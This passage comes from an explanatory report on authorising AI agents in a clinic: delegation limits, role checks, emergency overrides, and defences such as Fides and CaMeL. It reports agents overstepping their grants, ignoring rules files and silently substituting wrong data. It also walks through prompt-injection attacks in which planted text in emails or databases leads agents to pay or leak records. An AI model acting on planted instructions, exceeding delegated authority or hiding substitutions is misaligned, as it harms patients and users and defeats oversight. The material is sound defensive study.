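where ∩ means "only what is in both". For a spending limit, the equivalent is the smallest limit in the chain.

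Suppose Dr Lind wants the scan on a disc. Dana gives the job to an orchestrating agent, which splits it between an imaging sub-agent and a courier sub-agent.

| Principal | Own permissions | Own limit | Authority in this chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | archive, calendar, mail, payments | $500 | archive, calendar, mail, payments; $500 |
| Orchestrating agent | archive, mail, payments | $200 | archive, mail, payments; $200 |
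| Imaging sub-agent | archive, calendar, payments | $50 | archive, payments; $50 |
| Courier sub-agent | mail, payments, courier discount account | $300 | mail, payments; $200 |

The imaging sub-agent can't read the calendar on this job because the orchestrating agent has no calendar permission to pass on, even though Dana can read it and the sub-agent's own settings allow it. The courier sub-agent's limit falls from $300 to $200. The two sub-agents' limits add up to $250, so the clinic needs another rule to keep their combined spending within $200.

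The courier sub-agent has also lost its discount account, which seems too strict. Bucci allows a delegate to combine the authority it received with permissions it holds independently, as long as it never passes on authority it lacks. If the sub-agent's operator gave it the account for such bookings, using it requires no authority from Dana beyond what Dana granted. The intersection is therefore the right limit on the sub-agent's use of Dana's authority, but not on everything the sub-agent may do. Combining permissions does risk the confused deputy problem, in which an agent may use its own greater authority to carry out a request from someone with little authority. The safest arrangement is for each tool call to identify the grant it relies on.

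Forbidding agents to pass on any authority would prevent chains of delegation, but Bucci counts this as a failure too, because delegates who can't hand over a small part of their authority end up sharing whole credentials.

### Approval requirements along a chain

A chain could also lose a requirement for approval. Suppose the clinic demands a person's approval before anything goes to an outside address, but the courier sub-agent comes from a supplier with no such rule. Tripathi, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *A Policy Algebra for Trust-Preserving Agentic AI Execution*, set out rules for combining policies so that this can't happen. Permitted tools and data combine by intersection, budgets by taking the smaller, and requirements for approval by "or":

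H(chain, a) = H₀(a) or H₁(a) or … or Hₖ(a)

Here Hᵢ(a) is true if principal i's policy requires approval for action a. If any principal's policy requires it, the whole expression is true, and the procedure will not let the action proceed without evidence of approval. Tripathi and colleagues also prove that the combined policy is the least restrictive one that satisfies every policy in the chain, so combining the policies adds no further restrictions.

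Both results assume that every policy includes the right requirements, that the gate receives correct facts about the action, and that nothing bypasses the gate. The proof also takes the evidence of approval as given, so it can't establish that the approver was the right person. Tripathi and colleagues express the dependence on facts as an inequality:

P(unsafe action allowed) ≤ P(facts are wrong) + P(unsafe action allowed, given correct facts)

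The proofs concern only the last term, but the first term mattered in the tests. Of 128 outside actions that lacked a required approval, the gate stopped 121 and let 7 through, mainly because they weren't tagged as risky. For those actions, H was false throughout the chain, and the gate applied a rule correctly to the wrong facts.

The tests covered 1,936 actions, of which 842 violated a policy. A simpler gate that checked only roles and a list of allowed tools stopped 67.1% of the violations, and the new gate stopped 94.8%. But the new gate also wrongly interrupted 4.2% of acceptable actions, compared with 2.1% for the simpler one, and the share of tasks completed fell from 90.7% to 86.9%. Tripathi and colleagues designed the workload around their own rules, so another organisation shouldn't expect the same percentages. The gain is still plausible, because the simpler gate didn't check where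 a request came from or what kind of data it involved.

### Grants that outlive their purpose

Bucci lists five ways delegated authority fails without anyone breaking into the system. The grant may be too broad, or no record may connect it to the act. The system may check the grant only at the start of a session. It may establish who is acting and wrongly conclude that they should still be acting. The agent may misread what the person meant.

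All five get worse over time. Bucci uses "ghost execution" for an agent that keeps working with valid credentials after the purpose of its job has ended. If Mr Okafor moves to another specialist, the agent's token for sending updates to Dr Lind may remain valid for weeks, and software that automatically renews the token does not check whether anyone still wants the updates. Agency law handles this better in theory. Under the Restatement, actual authority ends when circumstances should lead the representative to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. A gate can approximate this rule if each grant records its purpose, an expiry date and an event that ends it, such as the close of a referral.

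The principal may also lose the ability to supervise. Bucci proposes that gates take account of whether the person behind a grant can still direct or stop the agent. They would use signs such as responsiveness and changes in behaviour to place the person in one of five states, from normal to permanently incapacitated. In the "impaired" state, the agent would stop accepting new instructions. The aim is reasonable, but software could take control away from people because of a brief change in how they type. Under the Restatement's much stricter standard, loss of capacity ends a representative's authority only once the representative has notice that the loss is permanent or that a court has ruled on it. Bucci acknowledges that nobody has settled who should decide whether an agent's principal has lost capacity.

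### Does "get this deployed" include restarting a shared server?

Priya maintains the clinic's booking page and tells a coding agent to "get this deployed", meaning to put her new version into service. The agent copies the files to a server, but the old version will keep running until something restarts it. The agent's credential lets it restart the whole server, which also runs the image archive.

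The credential shows only what the agent can do. Priya can't authorise the agent to restart the archive unless she has that authority herself. If she does, the next questions, as in the Hogan case, are whether a full restart is necessary and whether past practice supports it. Bill Hogan needed a helper because one person couldn't paint the building, but a full restart is merely convenient if the agent can restart the booking page without the archive. Past practice counts in favour if Priya knew that the agent had restarted the server for earlier releases and let it continue. It counts for less if those restarts happened at night and a radiologist is using the archive now. On these facts the agent should restart only the booking page if it can, and otherwise ask.

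There is a good case for reading all grants this narrowly. Bucci and Lu point out that human delegates can ask for clarification or decline to act when their authority is unclear, whereas automated systems act as far as their rules permit. They conclude that software needs more explicit limits. Asking Priya also takes just a minute of her time, while an unnecessary restart might interrupt people who never gave her permission to disrupt their work.

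The opposing case is that an agent which reads every grant narrowly is useless, because nobody can list every step in advance. Open Casebook illustrates this with a question: must someone who requests a brake repair also authorise the mechanic to use a half-inch socket and turn it counterclockwise? If Priya has to approve each copied file, she might as well deploy the page herself. Narrow reading can also defeat its own purpose, since Bucci observes that people who get too many requests grant broad authority to stop the interruptions. Tripathi and colleagues measured a drop of only 3.8 percentage points in completed tasks with a strict gate, but the gate applied explicit policies and did not have to interpret vague requests.

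An agent becomes useless if it applies one standard to every step. Copying files, running tests and restarting the booking page are ordinary parts of a deployment, affect only Priya's program and are usually easy to undo, so her instruction can reasonably cover them without further questions. Restarting the archive affects other people, so the agent should need clearer permission, which Priya can give in advance. If the people responsible for the archive agree, a standing rule (a permission for a class of actions) could let the agent restart the server between 2 and 4 a.m. when nobody is using the archive. A gate can enforce that rule without interpreting "get this deployed". For requests that no rule anticipates, something still has to judge what the user meant, and how well language models do that has to be measured.

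## Role checks, and how the three kinds of permission come apart

The clinic can let Priya's agent restart the shared server at night if "the people responsible for the archive" agree. The rule refers to people by role, so it still works after one of them leaves. Most organisations assign computer permissions by role too.

### Users, roles and permissions

The usual scheme is role-based access control, which Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) set out in *Role-Based Access Control Models*. An administrator assigns users to roles and, separately, assigns permissions to roles. Users get the permissions of every role they hold. When Dana joins a clinic, an administrator adds Dana to the "receptionist" role, and when Dana leaves, the administrator removes Dana from it, without having to go through a list of files and programs each time. This saves work because staff change more often than the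 permissions attached to their jobs.

A role can stand for competence (a pharmacist), for authority and responsibility (a project supervisor), or for a rotating duty (tonight's duty physician). Sandhu and colleagues distinguish competence from authority. Jane Doe may be competent to head several departments, but the organisation has put her in charge of only one.

Ferraiolo, Sandhu and colleagues (2001) gave the scheme a formal definition in *Proposed NIST Standard for Role-Based Access Control*, and the model became a US national standard in 2004. Users start a session and activate some or all of their roles. Their permissions in that session are

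permissions(s) = P(r₁) ∪ P(r₂) ∪ … ∪ P(rₙ)

where r₁ to rₙ are the roles active in session s, P(r) is the set of permissions attached to role r, and ∪ means "everything in either". Each permission allows an operation on an object, such as "send" on "scans". Roles therefore add up, whereas delegated authority can only shrink as it passes down a chain. An agent that picks up a second role gains permissions even if its task hasn't changed.

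Both papers mention that a "user" could be an autonomous agent but restrict the word to people for simplicity, so they leave open whether the clinic's agent should have its own role or borrow Dana's.

Two later schemes are more precise than a role that covers every patient. Attribute-based access control, as Surapani and colleagues define it, evaluates attributes of the subject, the object, the action and the environment. The clinic could allow a scan to go out only if Dana works at the branch where Mr Okafor is registered and the branch is open. Relationship-based access control checks for a link between the requester and the object, so a doctor could open only the scans of patients currently referred to that doctor. But with either scheme, somebody has to keep the attributes or links correct.

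### What a role check leaves out

The formula above has no term for why someone wants access. A nurse who opens a colleague's record out of curiosity has the same role as one who is treating that colleague. Adding "purpose" as an attribute helps only if its value comes from a reliable source. If the agent fills it in, the gate relies on the agent's own account of its purpose. A better source would be a record that exists for other reasons, such as a referral or an appointment. *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), a doctoral thesis based partly on access logs and interviews, recommends tailoring access to the process of care in roughly this way.

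The formula also leaves out the current task. Dana's role covers every patient's scans, so an agent that borrows it to send one scan could send any of them. Sandhu and colleagues do allow a permission as narrow as reading a single file, and the clinic could in theory create a role for each task. But the roles would then change as often as the tasks do, which amounts to issuing a grant for each task.

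A role check also covers only one action at a time. Sandhu and colleagues exclude sequences of operations from their model, such as the steps that turn a purchase requisition into an order. Agents, however, produce long sequences of actions. An agent that reads 50 patient records to write appointment reminders may pass 50 role checks and end up with a file that the clinic would never have released as a whole. Surapani and colleagues count limits on this kind of accumulation among the main unsolved problems in authorising agents.

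Finally, if Mr Okafor withdraws his agreement, Dana is still a receptionist, so the role check gives the same result.

### Separation of duties and two-person approval

Organisations often divide a sensitive job so that nobody can complete it alone. For instance, one employee requests a payment and another approves it. Ferraiolo and colleagues say this separation of duties aims to ensure that fraud and major errors require collusion.

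A static rule applies when an administrator assigns roles. Ferraiolo and colleagues define it by a set of roles and a number n, where nobody may hold n or more roles from the set. A company with four purchasing roles might bar anyone from holding three or more of them. A dynamic rule applies when people activate their roles. One person may hold both the cashier and supervisor roles, but has to drop the cashier role and close the cash drawer before approving corrections as a supervisor.

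Two-person approval applies the idea to a single act, which goes ahead only if two people say yes.

An agent that inherits its operator's role can defeat both arrangements. Suppose Dana's agent has its own account with Dana's permissions. The agent requests a payment, and Dana approves it. The payment system treats the rule as satisfied because the account names differ, although only one person took part. Sandhu and colleagues warned in 1996 that separation breaks down if one person has two user identifiers. The remedy is to count the people behind the accounts, so that an agent and its operator count as one.

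That remedy doesn't cover every case. Suppose Dana's agent requests the payment and the practice manager has told another agent to clear routine approvals. A different person is now responsible for each account, but neither has looked at the invoice. Ferraiolo and colleagues note that organisations give the separate tasks to people with different skills or divergent interests. If both agents run on the same model and read the same misleading invoice, they could easily make the same mistake, and the second check would add little. So the clinic should require a person to make the second decision whenever the sum is large enough to justify two-person approval.

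Software can enforce some of this by keeping a history. Zhou and Zhang describe a system, Bounded Agents, that records what has happened in a session and rejects prohibited combinations of actions, which could include requesting and approving the same payment. Its guarantee depends on the restrictions being adequate and on the system deciding about actions one at a time. An organisation that runs many agents in parallel would have to make sure that the system still decides this way.

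### Shared service accounts

A service account is a login for software instead of a person. If all the clinic's staff use the assistant through a single service account, that account needs every permission any of them might require. When Dana asks the assistant for something, the image archive checks the account's role, not Dana's. A receptionist can therefore get results that only a radiologist should get, and the archive's log attributes every request to "clinic-assistant".

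Shared accounts also weaken separation of duties, because a rule that compares account names can't distinguish the employee who requested a payment from the one who approved it. Sandhu and colleagues require a one-to-one match between user identifiers and people. A shared account breaks that match by giving several people one identifier, whereas Dana's two accounts gave one person two.

Service accounts are reasonable when no person is involved at the time. For example, a program that backs up the archive every night can have its own account with a narrow role. When an agent acts for someone, an on-behalf-of credential lets the archive check the permissions of both the agent and the person, so the agent can no longer use its broad permissions to do something the person isn't allowed to do.

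### Emergency override

In hospitals, a strict role check will sometimes keep a clinician from a record they urgently need to treat a patient. Many systems therefore have an override, known as "breaking the glass". In the version Henry (2025) describes in *Myth or fact?*, an article for the American Medical Association, users have to authenticate again and give a specific reason, and security or compliance staff monitor each access.

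The override is supposed to be rare. In *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, Rostad and Edsberg (2006) studied the access logs of a hospital that relied heavily on it and found the overrides "too frequent and widespread to be considered exceptions". Nobody could audit the logs properly because they were too large and the reasons recorded in them were too uninformative.

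In Australia's national system, My Health Record, patients can set a code that restricts who may open their record, and a provider may override it to deal with a serious threat to someone's health or safety. In 2019 the Australian National Audit Office reported that overrides had risen from 80 in July 2018 to 205 in March 2019. That was only about 0.1% of all accesses, but just 8.2% of the overrides opened a record that the patient had restricted. In the rest there was nothing to override, which suggests that staff were using the emergency function for routine access.

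By 2022, uses of the emergency override in My Health Record had reached 6,557 a year, or about 546 a month, according to *Handling of personal information emergency access in the My Health Record system*, a 2024 assessment by the OAIC, Australia's privacy regulator. The OAIC surveyed 300 general practices and pharmacies. All of them had used the override that year, but 65% of those that answered the question said they hadn't. Less than 13% of respondents reviewed their access logs.

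The survey is better evidence of poor supervision than of widespread snooping. Over 63% of respondents gave no reason for using the override that matched the law's emergency provision, but this figure probably overstates the problem because it seems to include many who thought they never used the override. Only 5% gave only unauthorised reasons, and 65 respondents said the patient had consented, which can make access lawful without an emergency.

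Emergency overrides would be harder to supervise if agents could use them. Having to type a reason restrains people a little, because it takes effort and they may have to defend the reason later. A language model can produce a fluent reason for any request with almost no effort. Access may also last much longer than the emergency. The Australian Digital Health Agency allows up to five days once a provider has invoked the override, and an agent could read a great deal in that time. It would be safer for the agent to alert a clinician, who can decide whether to break the glass. If no clinician can respond fast enough, the hospital could let the agent read a short emergency summary, such as allergies and current medicines, and notify someone at once.

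### Three cases at the clinic

In each row of this table, the agent emails Mr Okafor's scan to Dr Lind with exactly one of the three permissions missing.

| Missing | Consent | Delegated authority | Role | Common check that would wrongly allow it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consent | Nobody has asked Mr Okafor | Dana told the agent to send the scan | Dana's role covers releasing scans | A "Send this scan?" prompt, because Dana clicks yes |
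| Delegated authority | Mr Okafor signed a form naming Dr Lind | Dana told the agent only to find the scan | Dana's role covers releasing scans | A role check on Dana's login, because receptionists may send scans |
| Role | Mr Okafor signed a form naming Dr Lind | A radiologist gave Dana the job, and Dana passed it to the agent | Dana's privacy training has lapsed, and the release role with it | A role check on the agent's shared account, which still has the release role |

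When consent is missing, a second approval from Dana's manager doesn't supply it.

Sending the scan without delegated authority could cause a problem even though the patient agreed and a receptionist could have sent it, because Dana may have had a reason to wait. Perhaps the radiologist hadn't finished the report, or Dana wanted to check which Dr Lind the form meant. A gate that looked up the consent form would fail in the same way as the role check, because the form permits the clinic to send the scan but doesn't instruct the agent to send it.

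Someone without the right role usually has no authority to delegate either. If the job had started with Dana, Dana would have had nothing to pass on. In the table, the authority comes from the radiologist and Dana lacks a qualification, so one permission exists without the other. This matches the distinction Sandhu and colleagues drew between authority and competence. An on-behalf-of credential would catch the problem, as long as the mail service looks up Dana's current roles rather than relying on a list from the day the credential was issued.

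### Can one policy engine apply all three tests?

A policy engine is software that evaluates rules and returns a decision, which makes it the decision point in the arrangement that Yavatkar and colleagues described. Sandhu and colleagues had a simple rule for a system that combines role checks with other kinds of access control: access goes ahead only if all of them permit it. For the clinic this would be

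allow = consent and delegated authority and role

The rule is too strict. Ordering toner doesn't require anyone's consent, and some uses of patient data have a legal basis other than consent. The first term should therefore be "consent, or a recorded reason why this act doesn't need it". Scoring each test and adding up the scores would loosen the rule too far, because seniority could then outweigh a patient's refusal.

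The argument for a single engine is that it applies the same tests to every action and records the results in one log. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra, 2026) proposes something similar, a "governance control plane" that decides, enforces and records. It also separates access control, which covers the data an agent may reach, from "action control", which covers what the agent may infer, which tools it may use and what it may do. The clinic needs that distinction whenever Dana asks the agent to find a scan but not send it.

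The argument against using one engine is that it only combines facts from systems that other people maintain. *Handling Consent to Patient Data Access in a Hospital Setting* examined two Norwegian hospitals, where using patient data for treatment requires both a need to know and the patient's consent. The researchers simulated two consent scenarios in a workshop and found that the hospitals' electronic systems only partly supported them. Moving the rules into one engine would not give it access to consent recorded on paper, and a single wrong setting might disable all three tests at once.

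So one engine can apply the tests, but the facts should come from elsewhere. The engine should also return a separate result for each test. If the log records only "denied", Dana may look for a manager when the missing permission has to come from Mr Okafor.

The engine needs different information for each test:

- **Consent:** whose interests the act affects, which scan, recipient and purpose that person agreed to, and whether they have withdrawn.
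- **Delegated authority:** who asked for the task, what limits and expiry date they set, and which principals stand between them and the agent.
- **Role:** whom the agent is acting for, which roles that person holds now, and what the agent's own role permits.

Surapani and colleagues propose describing each tool call by its chain of principals, operation, target, arguments, delegated scope, context and provenance (the record of where information came from). This covers most of the list but has no separate entry for the person affected. Their hierarchy of principals puts "human users or data subjects" in its top layer. That works when people ask for their own scans, but it would put Dana and Mr Okafor in the same layer even though only one of them can consent.

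The person affected may also be hard to identify from the tool call, which might contain only an email address and a file name. The engine would have to check the image archive to find out whose scan the file contains. If the archive doesn't show this, the engine should hold the email and ask Dana to identify the patient.

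## Documents and messages that appear to give permission

Dana can answer some of the engine's questions, such as whose scan a file contains. But the agent also reads text that may look like an answer. Suppose it searches the clinic's inbox for Dr Lind's address. The message it finds gives the address and says that all scans should also go to a colleague, Dr Bassi. The agent can use the address for the job Dana gave it, but if it also follows the request, it will send Mr Okafor's scan to someone neither he nor Dana has mentioned.

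### Evidence and authority

Zhou and Zhang use a similar example. A user permits an agent to send a report to the contact at a partner organisation. A trusted directory identifies the contact as Alice, and a retrieved document contains a request to copy in Bob. Both texts are relevant to the task, but only the directory entry is evidence that settles who the permitted recipient is. Copying in Bob would be a new disclosure, which only someone entitled to extend the permission can approve.

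A source can be reliable about facts without having the authority to grant permission. Dr Lind, for example, is the best source for their own mailing address, but can't waive Mr Okafor's privacy or extend Dana's instruction.

Restricting the form of an answer doesn't prevent the wrong source from giving permission. Zhou and Zhang imagine a workflow that asks a source whether a draft is approved for external release and accepts only "yes" or "no". A one-word answer leaves no room for a planted instruction, but a "yes" from the wrong source could still release a confidential draft.

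Some documents do record real permission. Mr Okafor's signed form is evidence that he used his own authority to consent. An email in his name asking the clinic to send the scan to his brother is harder to classify. He is entitled to agree to that, but the clinic doesn't know whether he wrote it. The agent should show Dana the email and wait.

Users can also allow an agent in advance to follow instructions from a particular source. In Zhou and Zhang's example, an agent may follow instructions in a manager's task list, but only for a limited set of actions that the user has already permitted.

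### The confused deputy

Programs had trouble keeping different people's authority apart long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, a program that translates source code, in a directory called SYSX. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output. The staff also wanted statistics on which language features people used, so they had the compiler write these to a file in SYSX and gave it a licence to write to any file there.

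SYSX also held the billing records. A user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The operating system let the compiler open the file because the compiler had a licence for SYSX, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

Hardy could find no faulty line of code. The code that wrote debugging output was correct until the staff gave the compiler its licence. Blocking all output to SYSX would have stopped people with a legitimate reason to write there, while blocking only the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed. The compiler had authority from both its licence and the user who ran it. Its programmers intended it to use the licence to write the statistics and the user's authority to write the debugging output, but it had no way to specify which authority applied to which file.

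Tymshare added a command that let a program choose between its two authorities. But some programs needed more than two, and files weren't the only things that needed protection. Hardy preferred capabilities, the transferable permissions that macaroons and similar tokens provide. The user would give the compiler a capability instead of a file name, and the capability would identify the output file and permit writing to it. Users without permission to write to the billing file would have no capability for it, so they couldn't give one to the compiler.

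### Prompt injection as borrowed authority

Prompt injection means planting instructions in content that an agent will read, such as an email or a web page. Willison connected it with confused deputies in a 2023 blog post, and Surapani and colleagues develop the argument. In their example, a user asks an agent to summarise the invoices in an inbox, and one message requests a payment. The agent passes the request to a finance sub-agent but leaves out the restriction that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and pays. The agent has used its authority over the account on behalf of the message's writer, who had none.

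On this view, the possible damage depends much more on how much authority the agent has when it reads the text than on how cleverly the text is written. Filters that look for suspicious wording reduce the risk, but an attacker can keep trying. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison says that a 95% detection rate counts as a failure in web security. A gate that blocks all payments during a read-only job works without having to detect malicious text.

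The analogy is weaker for the deputy itself. Tymshare's compiler used separate pieces of code for statistics and debugging output, so a programmer could attach the right authority to each. A language model has no such separation, according to *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) by David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. The model predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the preceding text, whether instructions or data. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable" and expects that designers can reduce the risk but not eliminate it.

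A planted instruction can also change the agent's task, whereas Hardy's user only supplied a file name and the compiler went on compiling. This limits the protection that capabilities give. Surapani and colleagues argue that strict use of capabilities prevents untrusted text from using unrelated authority. That is true of authority the agent doesn't hold, but if it has one capability for writing to Dr Lind and another for writing to an insurer, planted text might still lead it to send the scan to the insurer. In Hardy's solution, by contrast, fixed code chose which capability to use.

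David C recommends a simple rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule would have prevented the invoice payment, but it would also stop the agent from sending Dr Lind the scan after reading Dr Lind's message, even though Dana asked it to. A more precise rule has to account for which text influenced which part of the action.

### Labels that travel with data

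Provenance tracking attaches labels to data and carries them through every later step. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes the two usual kinds of label. An integrity label marks data as trusted or untrusted, and a confidentiality label marks it as public or secret.

Fides, a system from Microsoft that Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) present in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, can also use a list of permitted readers as the confidentiality label. When the agent combines two items, the result is trusted only if both were trusted, and its readers are

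readers(x combined with y) = readers(x) ∩ readers(y)

Suppose Dana and the radiologist may read both a scan and a staff note, while Dr Lind may read only the scan and the practice manager may read only the note. If an email contains both, only Dana and the radiologist may read it.

Fides can apply two rules just before a tool call:

- **Trust rule:** a consequential call may go ahead only if the choice of tool and its arguments depend entirely on trusted data.
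- **Reader rule:** a call that sends data may go ahead only if every recipient is a permitted reader of that data.

The reader rule blocks the copy to Dr Bassi. But planted text could still get the agent to send Dr Lind the scan before the radiologist has finished the report, because Dr Lind is a permitted reader. The trust rule would stop that, because untrusted text influenced the call.

In a basic agent, the trust rule also blocks a lot of legitimate work. Anything in a model's context might affect its next output, so after the agent reads one untrusted email, everything it proposes counts as untrusted. Fides avoids this by storing untrusted results in variables and showing the model only their names. If the user wants a summary of three emails sent to a colleague, the process is:

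1. The model calls the mail tool. Fides stores the emails in a variable, labelled untrusted.
2. The model asks a second model, which has no tools, to summarise the variable. Fides stores the summary in another untrusted variable.
3. The model calls the messaging tool, taking the colleague's name from the user's request and giving the summary variable as the message.
4. Fides checks that the choice of tool and the recipient are trusted, and sends the message. The policy allows untrusted content in the message itself.

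Planted text could make the summary wrong or empty, but couldn't redirect it. Sometimes the main model needs a fact from the emails before it can continue, such as whether anyone has requested a meeting, and Fides can then limit the second model's answer to yes or no. This works for deciding whether to look for a meeting date, but if the question is whether someone has approved a disclosure, the system still has to check whose email the answer came from.

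### Planning before reading

CaMeL, which researchers at Google and ETH Zurich introduced in 2025, sets the plan before the agent reads any untrusted data. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes the design. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the tools, then writes a complete program for the task. A separate interpreter runs the program, records which earlier values each new value depends on, and checks the security policy at every tool call. As in Fides, a second model without tools handles untrusted text, an arrangement Willison proposed in 2023.

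Planted text can affect which of the program's existing steps run, although it can't add new ones. If the program books a courier whenever Dr Lind's reply is marked urgent, a forged reply marked urgent can trigger the booking.

Costa and colleagues tested Fides on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with planted instructions. With no policy checks, a basic agent running on the model GPT-4o carried out 152 of the planted instructions. Fides without checks carried out 21, because nothing stopped the model from opening an untrusted variable and acting on its contents. With the checks on, neither agent carried out any, once the researchers had set aside cases that the benchmark misjudged. The checks did reduce how much useful work the agents completed when nobody was attacking them:

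| Tasks completed (%) | Basic agent, no checks | Basic agent, with checks | Fides, with checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack messaging | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

Fides beat the basic agent with checks in every area except travel. The travel policy allowed many tools to run on untrusted data, so hiding the data helped little, and GPT-4o often mishandled the variables. With a stronger model, o1, Fides completed 68% of the travel tasks. Its average lead over the basic agent with checks rose from about 8 percentage points to 16.

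The absence of successful attacks may not carry over to real organisations. Costa and colleagues labelled a field untrusted if at least one attack in the benchmark used it. A real organisation can't label fields this way because it doesn't have a list of the attacks it will face.

Fides blocked, by design, some banking tasks in which the user asks the agent to read a file and do what it says, such as schedule a payment. Reading the file makes the context untrusted, so the payment can't go ahead. But a user who says "pay the bill in this file" is allowing the agent to use the file to decide the amount. A label that can only be "trusted" or "untrusted" can't express that the file may set an amount of up to $200 but may not change the payee.

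Later systems are designed to recover some of the lost work. Zhou and Zhang report that Prudentia, the system from Kolluri and colleagues, accounts for labels when it plans, so it needs fewer approvals. It also distinguishes permission to trust some data from approval to perform an action. APPA uses isolated branches and recovery rules to continue after a policy blocks a step. SPIDES extends labels to parts of web pages and checks them when an agent types or clicks.

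### Instructions passed between agents

Labels can also disappear when one agent gives work to another. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that a sub-agent receives the orchestrating agent's instruction as its user message, which makes any task look fully authorised. If the clinic's orchestrating agent tells a mail sub-agent to send the scan to Dr Lind and Dr Bassi, nothing in the instruction shows that Dr Bassi's name came from an email.

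Peters-Gill and colleagues showed that CaMeL doesn't prevent this, even when every agent uses it. They built a system from an orchestrating agent, a database agent and a notification agent, and asked it to send Julie a summary of job applicants over Slack. They also planted an instruction in the database. The plans of the orchestrating agent and the database agent didn't change, because neither planning model saw the data. But the orchestrating agent's program inserted the summary into the sentence that told the notification agent what to do. With no check on where the words in that sentence came from, the notification agent's planning model read all of it as a user's request and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to an outside address.

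Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". They prove that it is possible in any hierarchy of two or more such agents with a tool that returns untrusted data, under a mild assumption about what users can ask for. Their solution, multi-CaMeL, uses one channel for instructions and another for data. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, while data passes to the next agent in variables that keep their labels. The mail sub-agent might then receive the instruction "send the file to the recipient", with the file and the recipient in variables.

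This stops the email from giving the sub-agent orders, but the recipient's address could still come from the email. Preventing that requires a policy on who may receive the file, and Peters-Gill and colleagues ran their tests without such policies.

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested five models on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attack cases per model in each setup. On average, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. The success rate without CaMeL varied widely between models and was 36.1% against GPT-4.1 but zero against GPT-5.5. Stronger models may need less protection against these particular attacks, but they note that attackers who adapted their methods have had some success against every frontier model in a large public competition.

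The two designs also made agents less useful. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, using CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of completed tasks by an average of 21.6 percentage points, or 13.4 for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, or 0.85 for the strongest two. Most failures occurred because the planning model had to write its program before seeing any data, so the agent couldn't add a step if the data later showed that one was needed.

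In other failures, a sub-agent couldn't find data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby dates, which the rest of the program used without detecting the substitution. At the clinic, a sub-agent that can't find last week's scan might return the one from March, so a gate would have to compare the returned file with Mr Okafor's consent.

Anthropic uses a model to check hand-offs in its coding agent. The model reviews a task before the orchestrating agent delegates it, while it is still clear that the agent, not the user, chose the task. It also reviews the sub-agent's actions before the results go back, and adds a warning if it finds a problem. Agents can still change their plans, but the protection depends on the model's judgement. Anthropic hides tool results from the reviewing model so that planted text can't influence it. As a result, if the user never mentioned a job number,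 the reviewing model can't distinguish one the agent looked up from one it invented.

### Wrong and missing labels

Someone has to decide which data to trust. Costa and colleagues wrote code around each tool to label what it returned, and suggest that parts of a single email could have different labels. A mail server can authenticate the sender's address, for instance, but that doesn't make the body trustworthy. If the clinic labels too much as untrusted, the gate blocks legitimate work. If it trusts its address book but lets the agent add entries from incoming email, an outsider's text becomes trusted as soon as the agent saves it, so the label has to be stored with the text. Surapani and colleagues describe a similar problem with agents' long-term memory, where untrusted text from one session can reappear in another as established fact.

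The software that carries labels forward can also lose them. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter sometimes leaves a value marked as trusted even though an untrusted condition determined it, and that multi-CaMeL inherits this fault. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes part of the difficulty to CaMeL's use of a restricted form of Python, because some of the language's features make information flow hard to analyse.

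Summaries can also mix facts with approvals and drop the limits on what someone approved. For example, "Mr Okafor agreed that Dr Lind may see last week's scan" might become "patient agreed to share scans". Zhou and Zhang propose linking each claim in a summary to the original statement and to a record of what its source has the authority to decide, but they consider those links hard to maintain when a model combines or rewrites claims from several sources. A gate at the clinic should therefore look up the form Mr Okafor signed instead of relying on the agent's summary.

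## Where the check is placed, and which actions it sees

The location of the code that looks up Mr Okafor's form determines which actions it can stop. The request to email his scan starts as text from the model. It passes through the harness, the program that runs the agent loop, and perhaps through a gateway that several agents share, before it reaches the mail service. The operating system and the network carry it along the way. The clinic can put a check at any of these points or write the rule into the model's instructions.

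| Position | What it can see | What it can block | Who can alter it | What never reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written instructions | The conversation, including Dana's request | Nothing, though the model may decline to act | Anyone who can edit the text, sometimes including the agent | Any action, since no check runs |
| Harness | The conversation and each tool call | The calls it passes to tools | Whoever installs or runs the agent | What a program does once the harness has started it |
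| Gateway | Calls to connected tools, and their results | Those calls | The organisation's administrators | Local commands and direct connections |
| Service that owns the resource | Every request to that service, and its own records | Those requests | The service's owner | Requests to other services, and later uses of released data |
| Operating system or network | Files, programs and network addresses | Access to any of them | The machine's administrators | Work on other machines, and the purpose of a permitted request |

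### Written instructions

Coding agents usually read a rules file, a plain-text page that developers keep with a project. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, compared the security rules in 481 public rules files for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, with the program's built-in controls. Only about 4% to 16% of the rules had a matching control, depending on how close a match Yan required. The rest depend on the model following them, and developers get no warning of this when they write such a rule.

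Instructions can also disappear from the conversation. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files. In 56 of them the agent hadn't followed an explicit instruction, and in 28 the harness had lost the instruction while condensing a long session. A better model wouldn't help in those 28 cases, because the model no longer receives the instruction.

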